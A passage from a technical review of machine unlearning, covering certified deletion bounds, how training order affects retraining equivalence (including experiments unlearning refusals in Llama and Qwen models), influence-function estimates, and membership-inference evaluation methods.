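$$C \le 6\big(4(R+\eta M)^2 + 2\eta\sigma^2\big)\exp\!\left(\frac{4(R+\eta M)^2}{2\eta\sigma^2}\right).$$

For a tiny problem where R, M and σ all equal 1 and the step size is 0.01, the bound on C is about 10⁹⁰. If the largest curvature is also 1, the theorem guarantees that the gap at α = 2 will halve only after around 10⁹² steps.

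Most of this is slack in the proof. If the gradient's length is at most 1 in a ball of radius 1, the loss can't vary by more than 2, so a barrier can slow the process by a factor of at most about e², or 7. The proof's factor is much larger because it relies on the noise from a single step to smooth the distribution. Smaller steps add less noise, so the bound gets exponentially worse as η falls, although the real process would only need proportionally more steps.

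A tighter proof would still have to use some specific property of networks, because the same argument about the variation of the loss allows a slowdown of e^44,000 when R = 20, M = 1 and σ = 0.03. Chien and colleagues suggest assuming more structure in the loss or replacing the log-Sobolev inequality with a weaker one whose constant may be easier to bound.

### Which examples take longer to remove

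The starting gap above is a worst case over all examples. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, replaced it with a bound for each example x, called its privacy loss P(x). The privacy loss adds up a term for every training step, and the term grows with the length of the example's gradient relative to the noise. An example that hardly affects the weights has a small privacy loss. The number of unlearning steps that suffices is

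$$k = A \ln\!\left(\frac{B\,P(x) + E}{\tau - \tau_0}\right),$$

where τ is the tolerance and A, B and E are constants. An example with 100 times the privacy loss needs at most about 4.6A extra steps.

The term τ₀ depends on how far ordinary training was from its stationary distribution when it stopped. Further unlearning can't reduce it, because the guarantee compares a model that has trained for longer with one that stopped earlier. The tolerance must therefore be larger than τ₀. The guarantee also holds in only one direction, from the unlearned distribution to the retrained one, so it could hold even if unlearning had missed a mode.

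To test the prediction, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They ranked the training images by estimated privacy loss and formed five forget sets of 1,000 images each, ranging from easy to hard. For each set, they counted how many passes through the retained data it took to bring the model within 5% of a retrained one on measures such as accuracy on the forget set. They averaged each result over ten runs.

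Forget sets with higher privacy losses took longer to unlearn, both with noisy training and with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The trend also held for another architecture and for a variant of fine-tuning that pushes many weights towards zero. Ordinary training adds no noise, so the researchers assumed a small amount when calculating privacy losses and found that its size made little difference to the ranking.

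Images with high privacy losses tended to have large gradients or low network confidence in the correct label during training. These simpler measures correlated strongly with the privacy loss, but the images ranked hardest by privacy loss took longer to unlearn than those selected using the other measures. Estimating the privacy loss required 35 saved checkpoints and about 20% of the training time.

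The experiments support the ranking better than the theorem behind it does. The theorem covers one example at a time, while the forget sets had 1,000. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues calculated a published bound for groups of examples, it did not distinguish between forget sets that took clearly different numbers of steps to unlearn.

They also compared the weights using loss barriers, where a barrier is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between two networks, beyond that expected from the losses at the ends. They first reordered the hidden units to make the networks as comparable as possible. Before unlearning, the barrier to a retrained network was higher for harder forget sets. After unlearning, it was about as high as the barrier between two retrained networks.

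This test is stricter than accuracy, but it can miss errors in the probability of each mode. Suppose there are two valleys, with retrained networks split evenly between them and unlearned networks split 90/10. An unlearned and a retrained network would lie in different valleys half the time, as would two retrained networks, so the average barrier would be the same in both comparisons.

### Certificates that add noise at the end

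Other certified methods for non-convex losses first try to get close to the retrained weights and then hide the remaining difference with a single dose of noise. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, get close with a damped Newton step. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, return to an earlier checkpoint and train from there on the retained data. The methods differ in what they assume and in what they count as retraining:

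| Method | Main assumptions | Gaussian noise | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin unlearning | Bounded weights and gradients, limited curvature | At every step of training and unlearning | Noisy training, run until it settles |
| Damped Newton step | Bounded weights, curvature that changes at a limited rate, damping above the largest curvature | Once, after the step | Retrained weights plus noise |
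| Rewinding | Bounded gradients, limited curvature, full-batch gradient descent | After training and again after unlearning | Retrained weights from the same start, plus noise |

None of these guarantees compares the result with an ordinary retrained network. An operator who would normally publish a model without noise must add noise to the reference too, which may reduce the reference's accuracy.

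For methods that add noise at the end, the amount depends on Δ, a bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. For ε up to 1, it is enough to add independent Gaussian noise to every weight with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 4.8 times Δ. When Δ/σ is large, the noise can guarantee an ε of roughly (Δ/σ)²/2.

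### Damped Newton steps

Zhang and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to a constant c during training. To delete data, they compute

$$\tilde\theta = \theta - (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla f_r(\theta),$$

where f_r is the average loss on the retained data, H is its Hessian and λ is the damping. If M_H limits how fast the Hessian can change and h is its smallest eigenvalue, the distance from the best weights for the retained data is at most

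$$\Delta = \frac{2c\,(M_H\,c + \lambda)}{\lambda + h}.$$

As λ grows, this bound approaches 2c, the largest distance between any two points in the allowed ball, and the Newton step shrinks to zero. With heavy damping, the certificate would therefore cover a method that leaves the weights unchanged and then adds enough noise to mask any difference between weights in the ball. Mu and Klabjan similarly note that choosing arbitrary weights in the ball would need noise of the same order.

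Measurements on a CIFAR-10 network with c = 20 show how this works in practice. The bounds include an extra term for approximating the inverse Hessian.

| Damping λ | Proved bound on the distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

At λ = 10,000 the step is tiny, so 26.17 must be close to the distance before unlearning. Smaller values of λ allow larger steps, but none brought the weights closer to the retrained ones. Two unrelated weight vectors of length 18.5 would be about 26 apart, so the retrained network probably ended up in a different region of weight space, as separate training runs do, and a correction computed at the old weights can't reach it.

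The accuracies on the 1,000 deleted images were as follows, averaged over three seeds:

| Dataset | Original | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| SVHN | 94.5% | 93.7% | 93.1% |

On MNIST and SVHN, the method moved the accuracy more than halfway to its retrained value, but the differences were about as large as the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-10 it had almost no effect. Test accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 percentage points on any dataset, and unlearning was more than ten times as fast as retraining.

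The networks stayed accurate because the noise was very small, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues chose the noise first and then calculated the guarantee, using assumed values for several constants in the bound. They report ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1, and a δ of 1 permits any difference. Even these figures look too favourable for the CIFAR-10 network. Hiding its actual distance of 26.17 with noise of 0.001 gives an ε of about 340 million. An ε of 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 127 on every weight, in a network whose weight vector has a norm of at most 20.

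The bound also stays the same however many examples the operator deletes, because it already covers the largest possible distance. This makes repeated deletions easy to certify, but the guarantee is no tighter when the forget set is small.

### Rewinding to a checkpoint

Mu and Klabjan keep the unlearned and retrained weights closer together by starting both runs from the same initial weights. The original model trains for T steps of ordinary gradient descent, and the operator saves a checkpoint K steps before the end. After a deletion request, the operator loads the checkpoint, takes K steps on the retained data and adds noise. If K = T, this is full retraining and needs no noise.

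The operator can also recover a checkpoint that nobody saved. A gradient step computes the new weights from the old ones, and if the step size is small enough, the operator can solve the same equation for the old weights. Solving it is a convex problem even when the loss is not convex, and the operator repeats it K times to go back K steps.

The original and retrained runs drift apart during the T − K steps before the checkpoint, because only one of them uses the forget set. If the loss has curvature at most L and gradients at most G, deleting m of the n examples requires noise of

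$$\sigma = \frac{2mG\,h(K)}{Ln\,\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}, \qquad h(K) = \left[\left(1+\tfrac{\eta L n}{n-m}\right)^{T-K} - 1\right](1+\eta L)^K.$$

The last factor is there because the gap may keep growing after the checkpoint, even though both runs then use the same data. With a strongly convex loss, the runs would converge on the same minimum and the required noise would fall exponentially with K. With a non-convex loss, two nearby runs can separate at a ridge, so the bound has to cover the worst-case growth in the gap at every step.

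The effect is severe with the constants from one of the paper's experiments, in which a network trained for about 3,600 steps to predict whether patients would stay in hospital for more than a week. The forget set was about 1% of the data. The next table gives the noise required for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Share of training repeated | Noise per weight |
|---|---|
| 0% | 505 |
| 50% | 475 |
| 90% | 249 |
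| 99% | 34 |

Repeating half of the training reduces the noise by only 6%, and even after repeating 99% of it, the noise would destroy the network. The noise required could be even higher, because Mu and Klabjan estimated L from 100 random changes to the trained weights. Their printed formula also divides the change in weights by the change in gradient, which gives the reciprocal of L. This may be a misprint, but if the code did the same, L would be at least 4.8 instead of 0.21, and the bound would be far larger.

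The experiments instead used noise of 0.01. For the hospital network with half of the training repeated, this gives an ε of about 48 million. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that all the certified methods they tested were accurate only at very high values of ε. They also trained in large batches, which the proof does not cover, rather than on the full dataset.

The second task was to classify photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, and the forget set was all the photographs of a few of those celebrities. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model correctly ranks a random pair of photographs, one from each class.

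| Model | Test photographs | Deleted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no noise | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| 37% of training repeated, no noise | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| 74% of training repeated, no noise | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Retrained, no noise | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| 37% of training repeated, with noise | 0.953 | 0.927 |
| 74% of training repeated, with noise | 0.953 | 0.900 |
| Retrained, with noise | 0.941 | 0.887 |

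Without noise, repeating 37% of the training moved the AUC on the deleted photographs about three-quarters of the way to its retrained value. Noise lowered it further, to 0.900. The paper counts this as better unlearning, although 0.900 is almost as far below the retrained model's 0.946 as the original model's 0.999 is above it. The guarantee uses the noisy retrained model as its reference, and that model's AUC of 0.887 is closer to 0.900. The noise lowered AUC by about three points on the test photographs and by almost nothing on the hospital data.

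Mu and Klabjan also ran the damped Newton method and Hessian-free unlearning, which stores a correction for each example during training and adds it when a deletion request arrives. Without noise, neither changed the AUC on the deleted photographs by more than 0.0002. Rewinding was the only certified method whose update visibly changed this AUC. It was also slower, because its running time grows with the share of training it repeats. Repeating 44% took 2.1 hours, compared with 4.6 hours for the original training.

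A high ε does not mean an attacker would succeed. Chien and colleagues cite evidence that models trained with differential privacy can resist common membership inference attacks even at an ε of about 10⁸, and they expect Langevin unlearning to behave similarly. At that ε, the guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of e^(10⁸), so it can't be why the attacks fail.

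## Is there one retrained model to match?

A trained network depends on the order of its training data, unlike an exact posterior, which is the same for any order because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods. Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions and then on refusals of unsafe requests. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so two models trained on the same data in different orders can end up with different weights.

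The same thing can happen with the four measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10. Suppose an operator fits them in two stages, starting from θ = 0. Each stage minimises the squared error on its own data plus a penalty (θ − θ_prev)², which keeps θ near the previous stage's result. If the operator fits 1, 2 and 3 first, θ is 6/4 = 1.5 after the first stage and (10 + 1.5)/2 = 5.75 after the second. If the operator fits 10 first, θ is 10/2 = 5 after the first stage and (6 + 5)/4 = 2.75 after the second.

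The exact posterior mean is 3.2 either way, because Bayes' rule carries forward the precision as well as the mean. After the readings 1, 2 and 3, the precision is 4, so the earlier result of 1.5 should count four times as much as the new reading, which gives (10 + 4 × 1.5)/5 = 3.2. The staged procedure resets this weight to 1, so it gives recent data too much influence.

### Gradient ascent from two histories

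Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove that this can make it impossible to match retraining. They consider ridge regression with more parameters than examples, trained in two stages as above. The operator then unlearns by gradient ascent on the average squared error over the k examples in the forget set. If X_U holds their inputs and η is the step size, the difference Δ between the weights of the two models follows

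$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X_U^\top X_U.$$

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the forget set's labels. M has no negative eigenvalues, so no part of the difference between the models shrinks. The part in the span of the forget set's inputs grows exponentially, and the rest stays the same.

In the example, let the 10 be the forget set and η be 0.05. Each step then multiplies the difference by 1.1. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 1.5 for both histories.

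| Steps | θ if the 10 came last | θ if the 10 came first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.75 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.86 | 1.23 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 1.72 | −4.13 | 5.85 |
| 20 | −18.59 | −38.77 | 20.18 |

The first model comes closest to 1.5 after seven steps and the second after two, so no single number of steps suits both. An operator who knew the history could stop at the right step. With many parameters, even that knowledge generally wouldn't be enough, because gradient ascent can't correct differences outside the directions that the forget set spans.

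The theorem turns this into a statement about predictions. Let d be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on m test inputs. After some number of steps,

$$d_t \ge \frac{\sigma^2\,\|P\Delta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t},$$

where PΔ₀ is the part of the initial difference that grows, ρ is an average of its growth rates, and σ measures how strongly differences in those directions show up on the test inputs. If both models were within ε of the same retrained model by this measure, they could be at most 4ε from each other. Once the bound passes 4ε, at least one of them must miss the target.

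The exponential growth matters less in practice than it may seem, because gradient ascent on a squared error doesn't converge. Each model also moves exponentially far from the retrained one, and after enough steps neither is usable. The proof also doesn't require the forget set to have been part of the training data. The theorem doesn't establish whether histories matter in the first few steps, before the models break down, which is the practical question.

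It also assumes that both histories lead to the same retrained model. That is true when the forget set is a complete stage, as it is here, but not when it shares a stage with retained data. If the operator deletes the 3 instead, retraining in the original order gives 5.5 when the 10 came last and 2.67 when it came first, so correct unlearning should produce a different model for each history.

Gradient ascent can also move θ in the wrong direction in this case. If the 10 came last, the trained value is 5.75, and ascent raises it because it pushes θ away from 3. Retraining gives a lower value, because without the 3 the first stage ends at 1 instead of 1.5.

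### Language models with four histories

Yu and colleagues tested the early steps on five Llama and Qwen language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, on instruction following, facts about fictitious authors, grade-school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the other three stages always kept the same order. They then made each model unlearn the refusals in one pass through the refusal data, or about 35 updates.

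This design gives all four histories the same target, because removing the refusals leaves the same three stages in the same order. If the unlearned models differ from each other more than retrained models would, they can't all match retraining.

The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of 21 phrasings of a refusal. A negative number means refusals became more likely. The learning rate during unlearning was half as large for the two largest models as for the others.

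| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

Every model unlearned the refusals most slowly when it had just learned them. The researchers also tried negative preference optimisation (NPO), whose updates weaken as the unwanted answers become less likely than they were in the original model, and SimNPO, which doesn't use the original model for comparison. The most recently learned refusals were the slowest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and algorithm. The two exceptions were SimNPO on the Qwen models.

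The four measurements show a similar effect. A model that has just fitted the 10 is closer to that value, so the gradient is smaller and the first step moves θ by 0.43 instead of 0.73. Yet retraining would move this model by 4.25 and the other by only 1.25. A good initial fit can't be the whole explanation in the language models, because for both of the smaller Llama models, two versions with nearly identical predictions before unlearning still diverged during it.

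Unlearning also changed accuracy on the mathematics problems by different amounts for the four orders. The gap between the largest and smallest change ranged from 6 to 83 percentage points, and exceeded 20 points in 13 of the 15 combinations. These gaps do not measure how far apart the models ended up, because models that start with different accuracies would need different changes to reach the same target.

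A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer also removes another. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two wordings of a compliant answer to each of 40 unsafe requests, along with a refusal, in all six orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one compliant wording. The other became much less likely only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first.

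Yu and colleagues did not train any models without the refusals, so their experiments show that a model's history affects the result, but not how far each model was from a retrained one. To limit computation, they repeated the main comparison with several random seeds only for the smallest Qwen model. Its differences between histories persisted over four seeds, though results varied more between seeds as unlearning continued.

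They conclude that, after staged training, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it matches retraining, it works without knowing the training history, and it uses only gradients on the forget set. The proof covers gradient ascent in a linear model, and the experiments add evidence for two related algorithms. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training, or rely on certificates that require more access to the model or data.

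In *IMU*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) use influence estimates for a network's last layer to set how strongly gradient ascent acts on each deleted example. They report that this preserves 30% more of the model's usefulness on average than uniform ascent, for the same amount of forgetting. But the method still uses no information about the retained data or the order of training, so it does not remove the difficulty.

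### What a stored posterior adds

Posterior-based deletion can also use the forget set as its only data, but the stored posterior contains information about the retained data. In the example, the exact posterior is the same whatever the order, and so is the result of deleting the 10. The theorem does not rule this out, because the deletion uses more than the final weights and the forget set's gradients.

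This protection requires an exact posterior. A Laplace approximation is centred on the trained weights, which depend on the training history. Suppose the operator uses the correct precision of 5 but centres the Gaussian on the result of staged training. Dividing out the 10 then gives 4.69 if the 10 came last and 0.94 if it came first, instead of 1.5. Deletion widens the gap between the two results from 3 to 3.75.

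The stored posterior limits how far the mean can move, so the gap does not grow exponentially. For two Gaussians with the same precision, deletion multiplies the distance between their means by the full precision divided by the retained precision, here 5/4. Further optimisation steps don't increase the gap. Deleting a small forget set would barely enlarge it, but would not remove it.

Training on the retained data can remove the difference between two histories in simple cases. If the retained loss is quadratic, as it is here, one Newton step reaches 1.5 from either starting point. In a network with more parameters than the data determine, the loss is flat in some directions, and any difference in those directions would remain.

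### Predicting a distribution of models

If retraining means repeating the original procedure without the forget set, it must keep the training stages in their original order. Each training history then has its own distribution of retrained models, and an unlearned model should be a plausible draw from the distribution for its own history.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) develop this approach in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* to predict how removing training examples would change the distribution of trained models, or of a measurement such as a prediction. They can measure this change by the shift in the mean, the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

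One way to make the prediction is unrolled differentiation, which follows a small change through the whole training run. Let s_t be the estimated change in the weights at step t if an example had been absent. It obeys

$$s_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,s_t + \eta_t\,g_t,$$

where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch and g_t is the example's contribution to the batch gradient, or zero if the example is not in the batch. Adding the final s to the trained weights gives an approximate draw from the retrained distribution. Repeating this with different seeds gives more draws.

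Differentiating through both stages of the four-measurement example predicts that removing the 10 will lower θ by 2.125 if it came last and by 0.625 if it came first. Both predictions are exactly half the true changes of 4.25 and 1.25, so the estimate accounts for the order but is too small because it is linear. An influence function that uses only the final weights and the full-data curvature predicts 0.85 and 1.45, wrongly giving the 10 a larger effect when it came first.

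The influence function replaces the whole recursion with a single formula. For one of N examples, with loss gradient ∇ℓ at the trained weights and average-loss Hessian H, the shift is

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\theta).$$

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions don't need the strongly convex loss, with its single minimum, that textbook derivations assume. If ordinary stochastic gradient descent converges to a local minimum, the unrolled estimate converges to the influence-function shift plus a component in the directions where the loss is flat. The Hessian has no inverse in those directions, so the influence-function formula uses a pseudoinverse, which leaves them out.

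The theorem also requires smooth gradients and step sizes that shrink, but slowly enough for training to reach a minimum. Near the minima, training must converge quickly, and any nonzero curvature must be bounded away from zero. The deleted example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions, or the estimate diverges. The estimate can also diverge if training ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

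The part that influence functions leave out generally depends on the training history, much like the differences that gradient ascent can't correct in Yu and colleagues' theorem. The new theorem also assumes that every batch comes from the same dataset, which is not true of staged training. It therefore supports the distributional approach for random seeds and shuffled data, but does not show that influence functions work for models trained in several stages.

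This method gives each trained network its own shift, whereas the MCMC influence function moves all posterior samples by the same amount. Each network still stays in its original valley. This matches ordinary retraining as long as the deletion does not change which valley each starting point leads to, but it would not restore an evenly split posterior.

A second theorem treats the trained weights as draws from a Gibbs distribution at very low temperature. It shows that, among smooth shifts of the samples, influence functions are the best choice for a small change in an example's weight. However, the theorem requires the deleted example to have the same loss at every global minimum, which excludes the two-valley example, where the forget set has lower loss in one valley. The theorem also divides the KL divergence by the inverse temperature, which grows without limit, so a fixed error in the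 split between valleys would disappear from the comparison.

### Hundreds of seeds to see one deletion

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the approach on small networks, one predicting the strength of concrete and another recognising handwritten digits. For the concrete network, the distributions predicted after removing a group of examples were closer to those of retrained networks than the original distribution was, in both mean and Wasserstein distance.

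Removing a single example had too small an effect to see in individual runs, and predictions for individual retrained networks had almost no correlation with the results. The correlation approached 90% for averages over hundreds of seeds. The original and retrained networks used independent seeds, so the method had found a real effect that random variation between runs had hidden.

That result used unrolled differentiation. Late in training, its predictions for the concrete data correlated at about 90% with those of influence functions, as the first theorem suggests. The flat directions also contributed very little to the predictions tested. Influence functions could find digits whose removal reduced the variation between retrained networks, but in a broader comparison only unrolled differentiation reliably predicted changes in variance.

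For that comparison, the researchers removed 20 random tenths of the data and trained 50 networks on each remaining dataset. In the concrete data, only 8% of the subsets with the largest effects on the mean also had the largest effects on the variance. In the digits data, the overlap was 11%. Choosing a tenth of the subsets at random would give about 10%. A test that checks only average predictions can therefore miss most of the deletions that change how much retrained models vary.

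An operator needs hundreds of networks to check the shift, but not to apply it. A more serious obstacle is that the exact version of unrolled differentiation tracks a separate quantity for each example or group during training. An operator who doesn't know the forget set in advance would have to either track many possible deletions or replay the training run, and the replay may take as long as retraining.

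### Why influence estimates looked fragile

Influence functions work well when retraining can lead to only one model. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) found that predicted changes in loss closely matched those from retraining without one example. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, extend the calculation to networks that behave almost linearly throughout training. The amount of computation their version needs depends on the size of the dataset instead of the network. With a penalty on distance from a fixed starting point, such a model has one minimum, so different training histories lead to the same result.

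Results for ordinary networks were much less consistent. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, first studied networks small enough to calculate the exact Hessian, trained on measurements of iris flowers. They compared how influence functions and retraining ranked the most influential examples. The rank correlation was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

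These retraining runs started from the already trained weights, so new random starts can't explain the errors. The first-order estimate itself was often poor. Basu and colleagues found that deeper networks had higher curvature and less accurate estimates of the weight changes.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

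1. Retraining from the original starting weights can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
2. Damping holds the estimate near the trained weights.
3. The original network has usually not finished converging, so some of the change during retraining comes from training for longer.
4. The influence function is only a linear approximation.
5. The calculation of the inverse Hessian is approximate.

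The first three caused most of the mismatch in every type of network that Bae and colleagues tested. The approximation errors were smaller, which suggests that influence functions solve a different problem fairly accurately. That problem is to raise the loss on the deleted example while keeping the network's other predictions and its weights close to what they were. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response. The variational unlearning objective makes a similar trade-off.

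The next table gives correlations between influence estimates and the actual changes in test loss for handwritten digits. Each row comes from deleting 20 random examples, one at a time.

| Network | Retrained from the original start | Retrained from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
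| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute such low correlations with retraining mainly to noise. This is plausible, because one example has a very small effect, and Jordan found that a tiny change to the starting weights can matter about as much as a new seed. But averaging over seeds would not correct the effect of damping or the errors that Basu and colleagues found when they restarted from the trained weights. Bae and colleagues also found that as they removed more examples, the linear approximation became much worse and the first gap grew.

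### Influence estimates from posterior samples

A Bayesian influence function avoids the inverse Hessian. Suppose an operator wants to know how deleting examples with total loss ℓ_f would change the posterior average of some quantity φ, such as a prediction. To first order, the change is

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi \mid D_r] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi \mid D] \approx \mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_f(\theta), \varphi(\theta)\big),$$

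with the covariance taken over the full posterior. This is the first-order version of reweighting, so φ rises if it tends to be high in samples that fit the forget set badly.

When we delete the 10 from the exact posterior of the four measurements, the formula predicts a change of −1.36 in the mean, the same as the MCMC influence function. Unlike a common shift, the formula can also account for movement between modes. In the two-valley example, it predicts that the right-hand valley's share will fall from 90% to 70%, which is about half the drop that deletion should cause, from 90% to 50%.

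This requires samples from both valleys, which are hard to obtain for a network. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore sample only near one trained network, replacing the prior with a Gaussian centred on its weights. The loss in this local posterior is a sum over examples, so the order in which the network saw them affects the posterior only by influencing where the Gaussian is centred.

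Kreer and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining an image classifier on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and comparing predicted with actual losses. The local method was about as accurate as EK-FAC, a leading way to approximate the inverse Hessian for influence functions. It took about five times as long as EK-FAC on this two-million-parameter network, but was about 100 times as fast on the largest language models tested. Its predictions were worse than EK-FAC's for a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

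These tests measure whether a method correctly ranks the effects of different subsets. An unlearned model must also change by the right amount, and a ranking can be perfect even if every predicted change is ten times too small.

### From an influence estimate to a deletion

Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, tested whether influence estimates could guide an actual deletion. They also derived the first-order change that retraining makes when the trained and retrained weights lie in the same valley of the loss. This change is the inverse Hessian of the retained loss times the forget set's gradient, with a factor for the forget set's size. Gradient ascent omits the inverse Hessian, so it can move the weights in the wrong direction even when it raises the loss on the forget set.

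Their experiment applied this change to the weights indirectly, using Deep Perturbation Learning, which alters training images so that brief further training should push the weights in the direction of the influence estimate. The researchers first had to correct the public code, which calculated the changes on cropped and flipped images but applied them to the originals. The code's changes to the labels were so small that rounding erased them.

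They deleted 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18 classifier and chose the altered version closest to retraining, which should favour the method. The table compares the method with Saliency Unlearning, which edits the weights most closely associated with the forget set. The membership score measures how often a test based on the network's confidence classifies deleted images as unseen. The last column averages the absolute differences from retraining in four measures, including accuracy on retained images.

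| Model | Accuracy on deleted images | Test accuracy | Membership score | Average difference from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.6% | 94.4% | 12.4 | 0 |
| Saliency Unlearning | 99.0% | 94.3% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Influence-derived images | 100.0% | 94.5% | 0.5 | 4.4 |

The network trained on altered images still classified every deleted image correctly. Compared with the same further training on unaltered images, altering the images changed the average difference from retraining by between −0.01 and +0.06 across three seeds. Wu and colleagues limit their conclusion to random deletions with this method. An influence-based change directly to the weights could come closer to retraining, because it would not require images whose gradients reproduce it.

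## How close do unlearned networks come when they are tested?

The simplest test compares an unlearned network's accuracy on the deleted images with a retrained network's. The network that Wu and colleagues trained on altered images failed even this test. Many unlearning methods roughly pass it, but that does not show that they match retraining. Researchers use five main kinds of test, and each can miss differences that another would detect.

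| Test | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Shares of correct answers on forgotten, retained and test data | Errors on different examples that cancel out |
| Divergence between predictions | Class probabilities, often averaged over networks | Differences between individual networks |
| Averaged membership inference | How well one rule for all examples picks out the forget set | Traces of unusual examples |
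| Per-example attack | One example's confidence across many unlearned and many retrained networks | Differences that don't affect the output for that example |
| Feature comparison | Activity inside the network | Differences in the final layer |

### Why agreement in predictions is weaker

All these tests use quantities computed from the model, so they can reveal a gap but can't prove that there is none. The bound that Nguyen and colleagues proved for predictions shows why. Let U and R again be the distributions of unlearned and retrained models, and let p(y | θ) be the probability that model θ gives to label y for some input. The averaged predictions are p_U(y) = Σ U(θ) p(y | θ) and p_R(y) = Σ R(θ) p(y | θ).

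Suppose we draw a model and then draw a label from its prediction. The pair (θ, y) has probability U(θ) p(y | θ) in one case and R(θ) p(y | θ) in the other. The factor p(y | θ) cancels in the ratio, so the KL divergence between the two distributions of pairs is just KL(U ‖ R). We can also split each pair the other way, into the label and then the model given the label:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, R) = \mathrm{KL}(p_U \,\|\, p_R) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_U}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U(\theta \mid y) \,\|\, R(\theta \mid y)\big)\big].$$

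The last term is never negative, so the divergence between predictions is at most the divergence between parameters.

The reverse does not hold because the last term can be large even when the first is zero. The last term measures how much the two distributions of models still differ once we know the label. In the two-valley example, both valleys predict the same θ², so the last term accounts for all 0.37 nats of divergence between the 90/10 split and the even one.

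Averaging predictions across networks can also hide differences between individual outputs. Suppose that, for one photograph, half of the retrained networks give "cat" a probability of 100% and the other half give "dog" 100%, while every unlearned network gives each answer 50%. The averaged predictions are identical, but a single network's output is enough to tell whether it was retrained or unlearned.

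### One rule for all examples, or one for each

Averaged membership inference has a similar weakness. Suppose a network is 99% confident in an odd photograph's label before unlearning and 60% confident afterwards, while retrained networks are only 10% confident. If the network is typically 90% confident on photographs it never saw, a rule that flags high-confidence photographs as training data will classify this one as unseen. Comparing the 60% with the 10% shows that much of the photograph's influence remains.

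In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters with an attack called U-LiRA. The attack collects the confidence in an image's label from networks that unlearned the image and from networks that never trained on it. It rescales these values, fits a Gaussian to each group and checks which Gaussian better explains the attacked network's confidence.

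The test used 256 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Each classifier then unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned networks. Half of these served as targets. For each image, the other half supplied 128 networks that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

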